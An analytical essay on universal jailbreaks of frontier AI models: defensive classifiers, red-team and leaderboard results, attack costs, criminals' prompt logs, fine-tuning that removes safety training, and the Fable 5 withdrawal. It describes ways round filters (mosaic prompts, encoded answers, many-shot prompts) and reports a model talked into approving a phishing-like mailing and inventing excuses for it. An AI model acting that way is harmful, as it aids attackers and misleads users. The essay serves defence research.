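Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged one query in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing for another model, Claude Opus 4.

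The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness, because so few jailbreaks were found. If the first and last designs were equally strong, and each query were an independent attempt, a split at least this favourable to the last design would occur about 15% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% from the earlier study's 0.38%, but the rate in the table falls by only about a third.

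Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no jailbreak can therefore be weak evidence that none exists. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues reported that a well-resourced automated attack had evaded the company's deployed classifiers.

### The same attacks on four models

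Each company tests its safeguards with its own questions, so the results don't show which company's safeguards are stronger. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues compared flagship models from four companies. They built attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tested only those that worked on at least half with larger sets of requests.

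| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large for the scoring to explain. The researchers initially ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning effort and Grok and Gemini at high, which if anything should have favoured the second pair, since more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. Expertise also made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of random ones.

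Biology was an exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models, though the automatic judge missed a third of real successes in that domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says a $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested".

The dollar figures also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 is the money spent on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A second estimate discounts near-duplicates and adds the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Outside biology, it gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, at $24, and its most expensive by the second. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

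For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000 on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If a share p of the possible attacks is universal, the chance of finding none in n random draws is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of the possible attacks are universal, and that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the bound.

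An attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and draws at random from FAR.AI's attacks would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak. If none of those attacks is universal, the search will fail however much the attacker spends. Another method could be cheaper, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the live model, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended targets. The bound is not specific to Fable 5 or Sol either. The same figure is used for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the search also found nothing.

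### What other testers have found

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did find one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests. Skilled people concentrating on one model may also find jailbreaks that a fixed list of attacks misses.

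The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though some now take far more work to jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies says the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Greater capability evidently isn't enough to make a model hard to jailbreak, so developers have to build defences.

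Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a similar probe and classifier for cyberattacks. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it did with Fable 5. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the new safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model, and Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had answered only requests its policy allows. The company calls jailbreaking these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". That caveat matters because 74 hours is a small fraction of the effort that went into the 2025 demo.

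Much of this protection comes from outside the model. Without its production safeguards or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. OpenAI has recently put more work into the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's attacking models wrote the fixed test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's work. Sol's low score suggests that its other safeguards account for much of its good result in FAR.AI's test.

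Well-defended models still give some harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, and the isolated successes do not amount to a universal jailbreak.

The same caution applies to claims by hobbyists, who share jailbreaks on forums and social media and supplied some of the ideas behind FAR.AI's building blocks. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards, according to the blog post *Fable 5 Pwned*. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying it, but a few screenshots could not show that the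 jailbreak was universal. That would take an independent test on a fixed set of requests.

Such disputes are hard to settle partly because reporting a jailbreak is awkward. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that looking for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for researchers may not clearly apply. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are and don't promise to act on them.

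Patching a jailbreak can have drawbacks. After a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic added a new classifier. According to F5's *Adversarial Tales*, the company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, but it also flags some legitimate coding requests.

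## How much universal jailbreaks matter for catastrophic misuse

Breaking a model's safeguards adds to the risk of catastrophe only if the attacker can then do something terrible that was previously out of reach. The usual argument that a universal jailbreak would allow this has four premises:

1. A project that could kill many people needs answers to many questions, so an attacker gains most from a jailbreak that works on all of them.
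2. The answers let the attacker do something that other available tools do not.
3. Malicious people can find such a jailbreak or get one from somebody else.
4. They have no easier way to get the same help.

The argument needs all four, and whether they hold depends on who the attacker is and which model they have broken.

### Many answers or one

Suppose a project needs answers to n questions, and each answer takes a separate jailbreak that costs c to find. The attacker pays n × c in total. A universal jailbreak costs U once, so it is cheaper whenever U < n × c. With 30 questions and a hypothetical price of $500 per narrow jailbreak, an attacker should be willing to pay up to $15,000 for a universal one.

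Biological weapons fit this picture fairly well, because the work has many stages and a mistake at any of them can ruin the rest. Cyberattacks fit it less well. A skilled group may lack only one thing, such as an unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run, and a narrow jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw would be enough. Anthropic allows for this in a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores broad techniques higher, partly because they are more likely to cover every step of an attack, but can also raise the rating of a narrow technique for a single severe output. An expert in biology who is stuck on one step might also need only one answer, so breadth matters most to novices, who need help throughout.

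### What the answers add

Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow, so measuring it requires a comparison. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Current models are much stronger, so the trial is better evidence that novices find laboratory work hard than that models cannot help them with it.

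The evidence for uplift is clearer in cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, compares Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the most capable American models, whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. On 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, the American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

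That gap is roughly what an attacker would have gained that summer from a universal cyber jailbreak of a leading American model. The gap was large, but the alternative, Kimi K3, was already useful, since it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

What an attacker gets out of a model also depends on the attacker's skill. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Novices built crude tools that they could not fix or improve. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had to keep persuading a model to continue. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems and ran pipelines for finding unknown flaws.

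These logs complicate the argument, because experts benefited most from the answers, whereas it is novices who benefit most from a jailbreak's breadth. The cases include spam, password theft and attacks that flood a server with traffic, which are all much less severe than mass casualties.

### Getting hold of a jailbreak

The attackers in the Talos study used no sophisticated jailbreaks. Often they just claimed to have permission, and the model accepted the claim. In one case, a man planning a huge mailing asked whether it was legal, and the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he said the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for the evidence against him.

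Universal jailbreaks seem largely unimportant for everyday cybercrime, because criminals manage with ordinary lies. Much of that work looks like legitimate programming or security testing, which developers want to allow. Lies would probably work less well for getting detailed help with a nerve agent, since there are few innocent reasons to ask for it. The sample is also skewed towards careless people, as someone with a valuable private jailbreak would presumably take more trouble to hide the logs.

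Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers relied mostly on closed models and that some appeared to be using compromised company accounts. A developer that bans such an account may lock out the victim and leave the attacker free to move to another.

For attackers who need a universal jailbreak, the cost of finding one varies enormously by model. FAR.AI's random search found them for $58 each on Grok 4.5. It found none on Fable 5, which implied an average cost above about $14,000. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without paying for a search until the developer patches it. A terrorist group without its own experts would therefore have to use a public jailbreak quickly or buy a secret one.

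### Easier routes

Attackers can also work without a jailbreak. Some in the Talos study split risky work across several sessions and files so that no single request looked very harmful. A classifier that judges each exchange separately has little chance of catching this. The attacker must know what the parts are and how to put them together, and novices lack this knowledge. However, an uncensored model might be able to do some of that planning, even if it is too weak to do the work itself.

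An attacker who fails to break the best-defended model can also switch to a rival model with weaker safeguards. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models from five companies. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Switching helps only if the rival model is capable enough for the task, so the risk depends on the most capable model that the attacker has the resources to break.

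Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the argument, because anyone can retrain them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reduced that model's refusal rate to about 1% with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Closed models can have the same weakness when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples. But a company that runs its own model can screen the examples or stop offering the service, while a developer that releases its weights, such as Moonshot, cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

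A model stripped of its safeguards in this way answers everything, permanently and in private, which makes it more useful to an attacker than any jailbreak. One attacker in the Talos study gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the task without refusing. Attackers would not even have needed to strip Kimi K3 to use it for cyberattacks, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them in the government tests.

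The argument therefore depends on closed models being much more capable than open ones. If they were equally capable, an attacker would gain almost nothing by jailbreaking a closed model.

Moonshot tried to preserve some of that lead when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it. As Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, given the source code, a hint and three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

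| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. Its advantage over safety training is that a prompt cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired, although someone with the right data could try to train it back in. But the effect is small compared with the jump from Kimi K3. DeepSeek's model is also open, so an attacker who can choose between the two loses less than five percentage points because of Moonshot's restraint.

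AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the overall frontier of cyber capability with an open release. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If open models keep following that closely, a jailbreak of today's best closed model will lose most of its value within months, because an open model will be able to do the same things. None of these comparisons covers biology, where closed models' lead could be longer or shorter.

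### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a single reported jailbreak as a threat to national security. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

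The administration blamed Anthropic's response. According to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the jailbreak would have been close to universal in cyber. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government was less concerned about other companies' models because they were less capable than Mythos.

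Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that officials had demanded the withdrawal within 90 minutes without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the technique a narrow, potential jailbreak and argued that withdrawing models for such findings would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

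Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same results. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

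Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, went further and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Her fuller account, quoted in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026), describes code with flaws that were already known or that the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers turned the repairs into test scripts partly by hand, which is work that defenders do every day.

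Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. If weaker models could find every flaw in the test code, the test could not show whether the technique gave access to abilities that those models lack. A more informative test would have applied the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it does not describe a test like this. The administration has published nothing to show that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was neither universal nor the easiest way to get these answers.

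The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique, and public access returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

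### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
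|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

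Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is zero because every security scanner already detects it.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it measures only the danger that one jailbreak adds, not the total danger. If two companies have models that are equally capable of finding serious flaws and equally easy to jailbreak, each could point to the other's model as an existing tool and rate its own jailbreak at zero. Yet attackers would be much worse off if both companies fixed their models. As weaker models improve, ratings will fall even while attackers become more capable. A government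 worried about the total danger could reasonably care about a jailbreak that scores zero, but pulling one model from the market would do little to reduce that danger.

### Can anyone build a model that cannot be jailbroken?

Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. One of them complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. By that standard every developer is at fault, since none can rule out a jailbreak, and two theoretical papers from 2023 argue that none will ever be able to.

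Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), proved within a formal framework that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a prompt exists that will bring out that behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more likely. The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each suitable sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part, as in Arora and colleagues' account of many-shot jailbreaking. Safety training that lowers the starting odds without bringing them to zero therefore only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

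The proof assumes that the model contains a badly behaved part that can be distinguished from the rest through text, that the prompt can be as long as necessary, and that no other system stands between the user and the model. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and provides no efficient way to find one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Finding a suitable prompt is sometimes easy, though. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker could write the necessary examples without any search, but that depended on the models and safeguards of the time.

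*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a different argument, which also applies to filters outside the model. It draws on a classic result in computer science that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. A filter therefore cannot identify every harmful program that a model might write. A capable model could also follow instructions to encode its answer so that the filter cannot read it. Finally, a user can use what the paper calls a mosaic prompt, asking for harmless pieces and assembling them into something harmful.

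The first two points assume that the filter must be right in every case. A real filter can err on the side of caution by blocking whatever it cannot read or classify confidently, though this means refusing some legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Mosaic prompts are harder to stop, because every piece may be legitimate and the harm lies in a combination that never passes through the filter. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, which is one reason Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

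Neither paper estimates what an attack would cost. The cost matters because a universal jailbreak would most help people with little expertise, many of whom also have little money. A government weapons programme could pay $14,000 or a hundred times that, but it could also hire scientists instead. Anthropic's stated goal is to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to detect and shut down the ones that work. This could keep such jailbreaks out of reach of most would-be attackers, even if the theorists are right that a universal jailbreak always exists.
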